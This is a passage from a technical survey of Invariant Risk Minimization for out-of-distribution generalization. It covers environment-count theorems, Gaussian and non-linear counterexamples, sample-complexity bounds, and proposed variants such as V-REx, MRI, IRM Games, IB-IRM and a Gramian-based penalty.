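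As in Theorem 4, the predictor has the weights $v = \Phi^\top w$. The rank $r$ of the matrix $\Phi$ is the number of independent features it keeps. The classifier $w$ is optimal in environment $e$ exactly when $\Phi q_e = 0$, where

$$q_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$$

is half the gradient of the squared error at $v$. The representation therefore has to discard all these gradients, but a matrix of rank $r$ can discard only $d - r$ dimensions. The condition of *linear general position* requires that, for every wrong $v$, the vectors $q_e$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions. No representation of rank $r$ can then discard them all, so $v^*$ is the only rule left.

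The required number of environments comes from counting equations. Suppose that there are $n$ environments. The first $d - r$ vectors can point anywhere, but each further vector must satisfy $r$ equations to stay within the same $d - r$ dimensions. That makes $r(n - d + r)$ equations for the $d$ coefficients of $v$. In general they have no solution once

$$n > d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, with this many environments, general position fails only on a set of measure zero, so matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]$ drawn from a continuous distribution would almost surely satisfy it. For 100 inputs, the formula gives the following numbers:

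| Rank of the representation | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 10 | 101 |
| 50 | 53 |
| 100 | 2 |

Representations of higher rank need fewer environments, but the data limit how high the rank can be. If 90 of the 100 dimensions are spurious, and their correlations with the noise vary enough between environments, a representation that yields the invariant rule has rank at most 10.

Exceptions of measure zero can occur in practice when environments differ in only one respect, as in Example 1. At every noise level, the correlations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with $Y$ are $\sigma^2$ and $2\sigma^2$, so the feature $2X_1 - X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Y$, and its best weight is zero. Adding more noise levels would therefore never reveal that this feature is not invariant. If the thermometer sticks at zero, however, the best weight becomes 0.5. The exception is harmless here because it only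 yields the zero predictor, which the risk term rules out.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a constraint that holds exactly. It does not determine the rank of the IRM solution or cover cases with fewer environments than it requires. It also excludes some simple problems. Kamath and colleagues point out that the two-bit model does not fit, because flipping a label's sign is not the same as adding independent noise.

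Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. For non-linear representations, they hoped to show that each environment again removes one degree of freedom, but could not formulate a suitable version of general position. Researchers also cannot create diverse environments at will. Splitting a dataset at random produces halves with the same distribution, and splitting it by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariant relation.

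### A threshold for Gaussian features

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski ask what IRM does when environments are scarce. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment, and the features are Gaussian:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The $d_s$ spurious features $z_e$, which the paper calls environmental, have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment. The learner observes $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ loses no information. The target is the classifier that uses all of $z_c$ and nothing else, with weights $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$.

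When $f$ and the representation are linear and the number of environments $n$ exceeds $d_s$, then under mild conditions every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features. If $n \leq d_s$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint and has a strictly lower risk than the invariant predictor. In this case, the exact solution of the IRM problem is not the invariant predictor, even with unlimited data.

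The proof for $n \leq d_s$ rests on a projection. For a single Gaussian feature with mean $\pm m$ and variance $s^2$, the best weight is $2m/s^2$. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore look for a direction $p$ of length 1 in which the ratio of mean to variance is the same in every environment:

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde\mu \quad \text{for every } e.$$

These are $n$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns, so they have a solution whenever the means are linearly independent. The feature $p \cdot z_e$ then has the same best weight, $2\tilde\mu$, in every training environment. A representation made up of $z_c$ and $p \cdot z_e$ satisfies the constraint and predicts better than $z_c$ alone because it contains more information about the label.

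The effect appears in a small example with one invariant feature of mean 1, two spurious features, equally frequent labels and all variances equal to 1. The two training environments have spurious means $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Both means have a projection of 1.41 onto the diagonal direction $p = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The table gives the error rates calculated from this model.

| Features used | Both training environments | New environment with mean (−1, −1) |
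|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Projection of the spurious features | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Both, which is IRM's solution | 4.2% | 71.8% |

If we added a third training environment with mean $(0, 1)$, the projection would no longer be the same in every environment, because its value in the new one is only 0.71. No other direction gives all three means the same projection, so IRM would have to drop the spurious features.

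The threshold needs a small correction when the variances differ. The proof for $n > d_s$ uses a condition on the variances that can't hold when $n = d_s + 1$, and the result can fail there. Take one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature with mean 0.8 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 1.7 and variance 2 in the second. The sum of the two features has mean 1.8 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 2.7 and variance 3 in the second. Its best weight is 1.8 in both, and its error rates are 10.2% and 6.0%, against 15.9% for the invariant feature. IRM would therefore select the sum, even though there are two environments and only one spurious dimension. Small changes to these numbers do not remove the problem. The proof works when $n \geq d_s + 2$, and with equal variances $d_s + 1$ environments are enough, as in the previous example.

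Either way, the threshold is lower than the one in Theorem 9. If the inputs have $d_c + d_s$ dimensions and the representation keeps the $d_c$ invariant ones, Theorem 9 requires more than $d_s + 1 + d_s/d_c$ environments. The improvement has limited practical use, because image data probably have far more spurious dimensions than anyone has environments. The lower bound matters more, because it shows that IRM fails below the threshold in this model.

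Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. With six or fewer environments, IRM generally did about as well as ERM and failed when they reversed the spurious correlations. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the better but spurious solution is then a single point that the optimizer can easily miss. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor. However, training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

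#### Predicting from spurious features alone

A lower risk would matter less if IRM's solution used only a trace of the spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the dependence can be total. A predictor that uses $p \cdot z_e$ and discards $z_c$ also satisfies the constraint. In any environment where

$$\sigma_e \tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c},$$

it makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor, as long as the labels are not too unbalanced. The two sides measure how well the projection and the invariant features separate the classes, in standard deviations. In simulations with random means and $\sigma_e = 1$, the left side was close to $\sqrt{d_s - n}$, while the right side is typically about $\sqrt{d_c}$. By this estimate, with 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions, the spurious predictor would keep its advantage until there were about 90 environments.

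The same construction works against other penalties. If the variances $\sigma_e^2$ are equal, the projected feature has the same distribution given the label in every training environment, so the risks are equal too. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes the variance of the risks, also favors the spurious solution. The paper does not cover gradient methods, but the argument extends to them. If the features and labels have the same joint distribution in every environment, so do the gradients and Hessians of the last layer. Penalties that match their averages (IGA and Hessian alignment) or their spread (Fishr) therefore cannot rule out the projection. If the variances differ, IRM and gradient matching on the last layer still allow it, because all the average gradients are zero, but Fishr may be able to rule it out.

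### A non-linear predictor that seems invariant

With a linear representation, IRM finds the invariant predictor if there are enough training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this does not hold when the representation can be any function. Their proof constructs a predictor that behaves like the invariant predictor near the training data and like the ERM predictor everywhere else.

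The construction relies on a property of Gaussian data in many dimensions. With variance 1, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from their mean. For 1,000 spurious dimensions, this is 31.6. A ball with the slightly larger radius $\sqrt{\kappa d_s}$, where $\kappa > 1$, contains almost all of them. The proof places such balls around $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$ for every training environment, to cover both labels. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

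$$p_\kappa = \exp\left(-\frac{d_s \min(\kappa - 1, (\kappa - 1)^2)}{8}\right).$$

With $d_s = 1{,}000$ and $\kappa = 1.5$, the radius is 38.7 and the fraction is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

If an input's spurious features $z_e$ lie inside one of the balls, the representation returns $z_c$ and replaces $z_e$ with zeros. Otherwise it returns both. The classifier uses the weights that ERM would give to all the features. Inside the balls, the spurious weights multiply zeros, so the result equals the invariant predictor. Outside the balls, it equals the ERM predictor.

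Only examples outside the balls can make this classifier suboptimal in an environment. The gradient is an average over all the examples, so it is of order $p_\kappa$. IRM's penalty squares the gradient, so it is of order $p_\kappa^2$, times a factor that grows only moderately with the dimension. ERM's advantage on the outside examples lowers the risk by an amount proportional to $p_\kappa$. For a fixed $\lambda$ and enough dimensions, the constructed predictor can therefore score better on the penalized objective than the invariant predictor. A finite training set makes the problem worse, because a million examples would almost certainly include none outside the balls, and the two predictors would be indistinguishable.

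In a new environment, the outcome depends on the distance between its mean and the centres of the balls. Suppose that this distance is at least $(\sqrt\kappa + t)\sqrt{d_s}$ for some $t > 0$. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, ten training environments, $\kappa = 1.5$ and $t = 0.15$, the required distance is 43.5, and at most about 0.002% of the new samples fall inside a ball. On all the others, the predictor is identical to ERM. (The published bound is much weaker because its proof uses a variance of $d_s$ along a single direction, where the variance is 1. The correction makes the theorem stronger.)

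If the new mean is also a large enough negative combination of the training means that the spurious correlations reverse, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus the small fraction inside the balls. This part assumes that the ERM weights predict reasonably well in every training environment. An exact reversal of one training environment does not cause the failure, because the balls around $-\mu_e$ cover it.

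Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to penalties on the variance of the risks, which is also of order $p_\kappa^2$. They do not consider gradient matching, but the identity $P = V + \|\bar g\|^2$ implies that the variance of the last layer's gradients across environments can't exceed IRM's penalty. The constructed predictor's classifier gradients are all nearly zero and therefore nearly equal, so penalizing their variance would not exclude it.

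Fishr needs a separate argument because it compares the variances of individual gradients, but these are also nearly equal across environments in this construction. Inside the balls, the predictor depends only on $z_c$, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, so any difference in the variances must come from the few examples outside the balls. Fishr's penalty on the last layer should therefore also be very small. The argument does not cover IGA and Fish when they compare gradients over all the network's parameters.

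### Overlap and structure between environments

Kamath and colleagues object that the environments in the non-linear counterexample barely overlap, so the representation can memorize the training environments. The relevant overlap, between the new environment and the training environments, is indeed tiny, though the training environments may be similar to one another. With 100 spurious dimensions, the new mean has to be more than 10 standard deviations from each training mean, and the distributions then share less than a millionth of their probability.

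But this may be the normal situation for data with many dimensions. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a shift of 1.4 standard deviations in each is enough. Real environments can also be easy to tell apart, as the X-rays from the two hospital systems were. The objection does show that the counterexample is not specific to IRM. No training objective directly controls a predictor's behaviour on inputs that are absent from the training data, so any guarantee for those inputs has to come from an assumption about the model or the environments. The theorem also proves only that a bad predictor with a good score exists, not that training a neural network would find it.

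Kamath and colleagues study the case where a parameter $\theta$ generates the environments. In the two-bit model, for instance, $\theta$ is the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. They ask when a representation that is invariant for the training values of $\theta$ is also invariant for all the others. They show that having the environments change continuously with $\theta$ does not guarantee this, by constructing such a family, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, where even training on all the environments with $\theta$ below 1/4 does not identify the invariant predictors.

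The result is much better if the probabilities are *analytic* functions of $\theta$, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near every point. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two training environments are then enough for IRM with an unrestricted classifier. An analytic function that is constant on a small region is constant everywhere, so the relation between a feature and the label cannot stay the same over one range of $\theta$ and change outside it. For the scalar classifier of IRMv1, the proof requires a set of training environments with positive measure, such as an interval of $\theta$.

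Two environments can be enough here, despite the threshold $d_s$, because the theorem assumes finitely many inputs. These allow only finitely many essentially different representations, and two random environments are unlikely to agree by chance on any that is not invariant. With continuous features there are infinitely many directions, and Rosenfeld and colleagues choose one to fit the training environments. For infinite input spaces, Kamath and colleagues also require training environments with positive measure. Even in the finite case, the theorem rules out only exact coincidences. With many possible inputs, some spurious representation may be so close to invariant that a realistic sample could not reveal the difference.

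Finding all the invariant predictors also does not guarantee choosing the best one. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, there are two useful invariant predictors. One uses $X_1$ and has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other uses $X_2$ and has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the predictor that uses $X_2$. In new environments, that predictor's loss can approach 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero. This can happen because IRM's condition does not restrict how the distribution of $X_2$ changes between environments.

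### How much data IRM and ERM need

The theorems so far assume exact solutions and unlimited data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives how many examples ERM and IRM need under different kinds of distribution shift.

They begin by proving that the invariant predictor is worth finding, which Arjovsky and colleagues had only asserted. Suppose that the mean and variance of $Y$ given the invariant features are the same in every environment. The invariant predictor's squared error then equals that variance in every environment. Suppose also that in at least one possible environment, the remaining features add no information about $Y$ beyond the invariant features. No predictor can have a lower error in that environment, so none can have a lower worst-case error. The equal-variance assumption excludes Example 1, where the noise changes, although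 the invariant predictor is optimal there for a different reason.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes but the average label given all the inputs does not, so ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as the data grows. If a spurious feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause (a *confounder*) with it, ERM stays biased however much data it has. IRM can still approach the invariant predictor given enough suitable environments.

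The table gives how many examples are enough to guarantee these results with probability $1 - \delta$. The learner chooses among $N$ candidate predictors, $L$ bounds the loss, and $L'$ bounds its derivative with respect to IRMv1's dummy classifier. The tolerances are $\nu$ for the risk and $\rho$ for IRM's penalty.

| Kind of shift | Method | Sufficient number of examples | Approaches the invariant predictor |
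|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | (8L²/ν²) log(2N/δ) | Yes |
| Covariate shift | IRM | The larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4N/δ) and (16L′⁴/ρ²) log(2/δ) | Yes |
| Confounder or effect of the label | ERM | (8L²/ν²) log(2N/δ) | No |
| Confounder or effect of the label | IRM | (16L′⁴/ρ²) log(2N/δ) | Yes |

Under covariate shift with a large set of candidates, the two requirements are almost the same. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, IRM's bound is 4% higher, provided that the term with $\rho$ is not the larger one. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better in this case. Their analysis assumes that every environment covers the whole input space and that the candidates include the correct function, so it does not apply to the barely overlapping environments of the non-linear counterexample.

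For the other shifts, IRM's weights end up within a distance of $\sqrt\rho$ of the invariant ones. The number of examples needed grows as $1/\rho^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. ERM converges at the same rate under covariate shift. These are upper bounds, so either method may need fewer examples in practice.

The guarantee for IRM applies to the linear model of Theorem 9 and requires a stronger form of general position for rank 1. The vectors $q_e$ must not only span all the dimensions but do so by a fixed margin, because sampling error could hide a smaller difference. The candidates must also exclude the zero predictor, which would otherwise satisfy IRM's constraint. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error. Ahuja and colleagues corrected it and report that the main findings did not change.)

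Ahuja and colleagues also extend the guarantee to a class of non-linear models, in which $Y$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ in the invariant features plus noise. They treat products of features as additional features and apply the linear argument to the longer list. The number of environments then has to grow in proportion to $d^k$, which is on the order of 1,000 for 10 inputs and a polynomial of degree 3. The mixing matrix $S$ must still be linear, which poorly describes how an animal's shape and its background combine in the pixels of a photograph. They leave non-linear mixing to future work.

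## The gap between IRM and IRMv1, and proposed repairs

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all of a predictor's outputs by a constant could lower its risk in any environment. This check is sufficient for the linear data of Theorem 9, given enough environments. Kamath and colleagues show that in general, predictors that are not invariant can also pass, and IRMv1 will select one of these if its training error is lower.

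Using a linear classifier on many features does not make the check stricter, because every feature in the representation can be a copy of the same predictor, and the classifier can then only rescale that predictor.

### A predictor that passes without being invariant

The counterexample uses the two-bit model of digit and colour, but the digit bit is now more reliable and disagrees with the label only 10% of the time. The colour bit disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The loss is again half the squared error. "Scalar IRM" in the table means the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ becomes very large.

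| Predictor | Weights on digit and colour | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | (0.8, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | (0.692, 0.246) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Scalar IRM | (0.625, 0.331) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The published ERM predictions give a loss of 0.30 in the test environment, not 0.28, but the order stays the same. Although the digit is the better signal in both training environments, scalar IRM relies on colour even more than ERM does.

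This happens because its errors cancel. The next table compares its predictions with the average label for the same inputs. The other two combinations of digit and colour mirror those in the table.

| Inputs | Prediction | Average label, colour wrong 20% | Average label, colour wrong 25% | Average label, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1, colour 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Digit 1, colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.5 | 0.976 |

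Full invariance would require each prediction to equal the average label in every environment. This predictor is too confident when digit and colour agree and too cautious when they differ. Rescaling its output would improve the predictions for one group and worsen them for the other. The two groups contribute 0.0069 and −0.0069 to the derivative that IRMv1 squares in the first environment, and 0.164 and −0.164 in the test environment. These contributions cancel, so the predictor passes IRMv1's check even where it predicts 0.956 and the average label is 0.

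The failure harms the confidence of the predictions, and therefore the loss, but not the accuracy. All three useful predictors have the same sign as the digit, so each classifies 90% of examples correctly in every environment.

### Why more environments do not help

For a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$, let $\rho$ be the correlation of the digit with the label (0.8 here) and $c$ that of the colour (0.6 and 0.5 in training). The scalar condition is

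$$a^2 + b^2 + 2\rho c\,ab = \rho a + cb.$$

Subtracting the equations of two environments leaves $2\rho ab = b$. If $b = 0$, the solutions are the zero predictor and the invariant one. Otherwise,

$$a = \frac{1}{2\rho}, \qquad b = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4\rho^2}}.$$

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, contributed this calculation to the paper. Neither formula contains $c$, so the two additional solutions satisfy the condition at every colour rate, including those that occur only in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues prove that the same holds for predictors of any form. In this model, the derivative that IRMv1 squares changes linearly with the colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them, and a third environment adds no information.

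Adding environments can still change which solution has the lowest training loss. Scalar IRM selects the invariant predictor only if the colour's average error rate in training is between about 29% and 71%, so colour must be a weak signal on average.

The additional solutions exist only if $\rho^2 > 1/2$, meaning the digit disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). This explains why scalar IRM succeeded in the earlier example, where they disagreed 25% of the time. A more reliable invariant feature makes the practical method worse, but the additional solutions never reduce accuracy in this model with the squared error, because the formulas above give $a > |b|$.

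The same failure occurs with the logistic loss when the digit is wrong less than 7.7% of the time. If the digit is wrong 5% of the time, and the colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, the invariant predictor gives the correct digit class a score of 2.94. The predictor that scalar IRM selects gives it 4.98 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.90 when it does not.

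Increasing $\lambda$ does not fix the problem either. In the squared-error example, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from ERM to scalar IRM as $\lambda$ grows, and the weight on colour rises from 0.246 to 0.331.

### Difficulties that full IRM does not remove

Closing this gap would recover full IRM, which can still fail. In an earlier example with two useful invariant predictors, IRM chose the one whose loss rose in new environments. Kamath and colleagues note that a stronger condition would prevent this by requiring the joint distribution of the label and $\Phi(X)$ to be the same in every environment, so that an invariant predictor's loss could not change. But no representation can meet this condition when label proportions differ between environments, and in Example 1 the condition would exclude $X_1$.

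With real samples, even tiny errors in the measured rates can also leave no useful predictor that satisfies the constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues suggest tolerating a small excess risk $\varepsilon$,

$$R_e(w \circ \Phi) \leq \min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\bar w$ ranges over all functions of the features. They leave open how to implement this, since checking it again requires an inner minimization in every environment.

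### Equal risks: V-REx

Krueger and colleagues proposed *risk extrapolation* (REx) in 2021. Its simplest version, V-REx, has no separate classifier. In the notation of Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, it adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R_e(f)\big).$$

With a large enough $\lambda$, this finds the invariant predictor in the counterexample. The colour's error rate only sets the proportions of different kinds of examples, so the risk of any predictor is a linear function of that rate. If the risk is equal at 20% and 25%, it is equal at every rate, including 50%. At 50%, colour carries no information, so no predictor can have a loss below 0.18, and only the invariant predictor reaches it. The invariant predictor therefore has the lowest risk of all predictors with equal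 risks. The argument also works for the logistic loss. "Extrapolation" here means that equal risk in two environments implies equal risk in environments outside their range.

The signal is weak, though. At the ERM solution the two risks differ by only 0.011, so their variance is about 0.00003. Even with $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the weight on colour is about 0.05.

V-REx removes the gap only by adding the assumption that the invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment. Example 1 violates that assumption. The only linear rule in that example with the same risk at both noise levels is (0, 1), which relies entirely on the thermometer. A strong V-REx penalty therefore selects this rule, whereas IRMv1 finds the right one in this example. The Gaussian counterexamples of Rosenfeld and colleagues also apply to V-REx.

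### The condition in reverse: MRI

IRM compares environments by the average label given the prediction. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) instead compares them by the average prediction given the label, and calls the resulting condition MRI, for "Mirror Reflected IRM".

They trace the failure of IRMv1 to the indirect way in which IRM compares environments. It never compares two environments with each other. It requires the average label at each prediction to equal a fixed function of that prediction, and the environments agree because that function is the same for all of them. With a scalar classifier and the squared error, the requirement shrinks to

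$$\mathbb{E}[fY] = \mathbb{E}[f^2] \quad \text{in each environment.}$$

The right-hand side now depends on the environment, so the left-hand side can vary too. For the non-invariant predictor in the counterexample, both sides are 0.70 in the first training environment, 0.67 in the second and 0.24 in the test environment.

The practical version, MRI-v1, compares the left-hand sides directly. If $m_e = \mathbb{E}[f(X^e)Y^e]$ and $\bar m$ is the average over environments, its penalty is

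$$\mu \sum_e (m_e - \bar m)^2.$$

In the two-bit model, $m_e = \rho a + cb$, so the values agree only if $b = 0$, and the invariant predictor is the only solution. The constraint is linear, so the problem is convex for linear predictors and the starting point of training doesn't matter. For general linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 eliminates all $d_s$ spurious dimensions if there are more than $d_s$ training environments and the correlations between spurious features and label are in general position. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they do not assume Gaussian features.

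MRI-v1 also relies on an assumption about the environments, namely that the distributions of the label and of the invariant features do not change between them. Huh and Baidya acknowledge that this is stricter than what IRM requires. Both distributions change in Example 1, where $m_e = \sigma^2(a + 2b)$, so the constraint forces $a = -2b$. The remaining feature, $2X_1 - X_2$, is uncorrelated with $Y$, so MRI-v1 returns the zero predictor.

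#### How much of the improvement comes from the optimizer

Huh and Baidya tested MRI-v1 on synthetic images that combine a coarse wave pattern ("shape") with a fine one ("texture"). The label depends on a hidden angle. The shape has this angle in 75% of images and a random angle in the rest. The texture has the hidden angle in all images from one training environment and in 80% of those from the other, but its angle is random in the test images. The "oracle" in the table is ERM trained on images whose texture is unrelated to the label.

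| Method | Optimization | Test risk | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Ordinary | 0.47 | 86% |
| ERM | Ordinary | 1.16 | 50% |
| IRMv1 | Penalty | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1 | Augmented Lagrangian | 0.51 | 77% |
| MRI-v1 | Penalty | 0.46 | 85% |
| MRI-v1 | Augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 | 86% |

The *augmented Lagrangian* method adds a term that accumulates constraint violations during training, so the penalty can have a moderate weight. It raised the accuracy of IRMv1 by 25 percentage points without changing the definition of invariance. The plain penalty, with a weight of 10,000, often drove IRMv1 to the zero predictor, whose risk is 0.69. Much of the difference between the methods in the penalty rows therefore comes from optimization, but 9 points of it remain with the better optimizer.

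With the better optimizer, IRMv1 matched MRI-v1's accuracy on coloured digits but not its risk. Huh and Baidya conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of invariance. They also tested two-class versions of the photographic datasets VLCS and Terra Incognita. On VLCS, test accuracy was 71% with MRI-v1 and 75% with ERM. On Terra Incognita, it was 36% and 39%, both worse than random guessing. They suggest that the environments in these datasets overlap too little for either IRM or MRI to work. The network they used was also small.

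#### Could IRM keep its own condition?

Huh and Baidya give two reasons for abandoning IRM's condition instead of modifying it. One is that a looser version also fails. This version requires the derivatives in IRMv1 to be equal across environments without having to be zero, which amounts to gradient matching on the dummy classifier. In the counterexample, the best predictor under this condition has weights of (0.625, 0.275), and its loss is 0.34 when the colour reverses.

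Their other reason is that the right-hand side still depends on the environment if the scalar classifier gives way to a larger but restricted family, such as combinations of a few fixed functions. They conclude that no meaningful invariance holds for IRM with a restricted classifier. This seems too strong. In the two-bit model, the non-invariant predictor has only two sizes of output, 0.956 and 0.294. If the classifier may combine $f$ and $f^3$, IRM also requires

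$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f - Y)f^3\right] = 0.$$

The errors at the two sizes would then have to cancel under two different weightings, which is possible only if both are zero. Adding one function therefore excludes this predictor. The risk is still convex in the coefficients of $f$ and $f^3$, so a gradient penalty can enforce the condition. But a neural network has many more output values and would need correspondingly more functions, each requiring another average to be estimated from samples.

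### IRM Games

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep IRM's condition but allow a much larger family of classifiers. Each of the $n$ training environments owns a classifier $w^e$, and all of them predict with the average:

$$w^{\mathrm{av}} = \frac1n \sum_e w^e, \qquad w^e \in \arg\min_{\bar w}\ R_e\!\left(\frac1n\Big[\bar w + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\right).$$

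This is a game in which the environments are the players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which no player can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier. Training updates the classifiers in turn to approach such an equilibrium.

The main theorem states that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, as long as sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose there are two environments. For any $w^2$, the first environment can make the average equal any allowed classifier $u$ by choosing $w^1 = 2u - w^2$. So if changing $w^1$ cannot lower its risk, the average is already optimal for it. The same holds for the second environment.

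The theorem uses whichever family of classifiers the game allows. If the classifiers are linear, the equilibria include the counterexample's non-invariant predictor, so the original gap remains. The theorem also covers ReLU networks of arbitrary depth, which can be flexible enough to close the gap.

The game may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose the representation in the counterexample passes on both digit and colour, and the classifiers are linear. The first environment's best weight on colour is 0.281 and the second's is 0.214. If the environments take turns choosing their exact best responses, the first raises its weight by 0.13 in every round, the second lowers its weight by the same amount, and the game never settles. The game has an equilibrium only if $\Phi$ removes the conflict between the two best weights.

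This matters for Ahuja and colleagues' proposal to simplify the method by keeping $\Phi$ fixed and passing on the raw inputs. They prove that this loses nothing if the alternative representations are invertible. An invertible representation keeps all the information in the input, including the spurious features, so an invariant predictor requires the average label given the whole input to be the same in every environment, wherever their inputs overlap. The theorem therefore covers covariate shift but not the two-bit model, where the representation has to discard information. They report accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much less variation between runs, but the results of the fixed-representation version need an explanation other than this theorem.

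### The information bottleneck

*Invariance principle meets information bottleneck for out-of-distribution generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) addresses classification tasks where the invariant features completely determine the label. Suppose the digit always matches the label. Then the rules (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) both classify every example correctly, whatever the colour. If only the number of errors counts, both are optimal in all environments, so IRM cannot exclude the second rule, which uses colour. That rule could fail in a new environment where the colour feature takes larger values.

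Their version of IRM, IB-IRM, prefers the representation that carries the least information. In theory it minimizes entropy, subject to IRM's constraint and an upper limit on the risk. In practice it uses the variance as a substitute and adds it to the objective:

$$\sum_e \left[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1} R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\right\|^2\right] + \nu\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi).$$

If the correlation between colour and label is 0.6, the outputs of (1, 0) have variance 1 and those of (1.5, 0.5) have variance 3.4, so the additional term favours the digit.

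This does not solve the problem in the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues. For any predictor that passes the scalar check under half the squared error, the risk is $\tfrac12(1 - \mathbb{E}[f^2])$. With two environments and outputs that average zero, the risks and the variance term add up to

$$1 + (\nu - 1)\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The four linear rules that pass have variances of 0, 0.32, 0.64 and 0.68, and the invariant rule is the one with 0.64. If $\nu$ is below 1, the objective favours the rule with the largest variance, which relies on colour. If $\nu$ is above 1, it favours the zero predictor. No value of $\nu$ selects the invariant rule. The version with an upper limit on the risk can select it, but only if the limit lies between 0.18 and 0.34.

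Huh and Baidya tested IB-IRM on their shape-and-texture classification task, with 50 random settings, and found that it did significantly worse than MRI-v1. They drew the weights of both penalties from between 100 and 100,000, so the poor result may partly reflect penalties that were too strong.

### A penalty based on the Gramian

Khezeli and colleagues proposed another penalty in 2021, in response to examples in which the IRMv1 penalty is tiny although the representation is not invariant. It uses the *Gramian*, the matrix $G_e = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]$ from the normal equations. For the squared error and a linear classifier, one natural way to use it is to weight the distance from the optimal classifier $w_e^*$ by one factor of $G_e$:

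$$(w - w_e^*)^\top G_e\,(w - w_e^*) = R_e(w \circ \Phi) - R_e(w_e^* \circ \Phi).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues had considered the distance penalty, which is the same expression without $G_e$, and the normal-equation penalty, which has two factors of $G_e$. With one factor, the expression equals the excess risk that Kamath and colleagues want to limit, and rescaling the features no longer changes its value.

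It also helps against the non-linear counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where only a fraction $p_\kappa$ of the examples reveals the spurious features. The excess risk and the gain from using those features are both of order $p_\kappa$, so a large enough $\lambda$ can make the penalty outweigh the gain. The IRMv1 penalty is only of order $p_\kappa^2$. The improvement is only theoretical, because a realistic training set would contain no examples that reveal the spurious features.

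The excess risk's insensitivity to scale is a drawback in Example 1. With the representation $(x_1, c\,x_2)$ and the classifier (1, 0), the excess risk at $\sigma^2 = 10$ is 9.09 for every nonzero $c$ and zero at $c = 0$. Unlike the normal-equation penalty, it therefore has no gradient to move an optimizer towards $c = 0$.

Any penalty that measures how far a linear classifier is from optimal is zero when the classifier is optimal. In the two-bit model, the best linear classifier on top of the non-invariant predictor is the scalar 1 in both environments, so any such penalty is zero there. Using the Gramian therefore does not change the gap between linear and full invariance.

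### IRM as total variation

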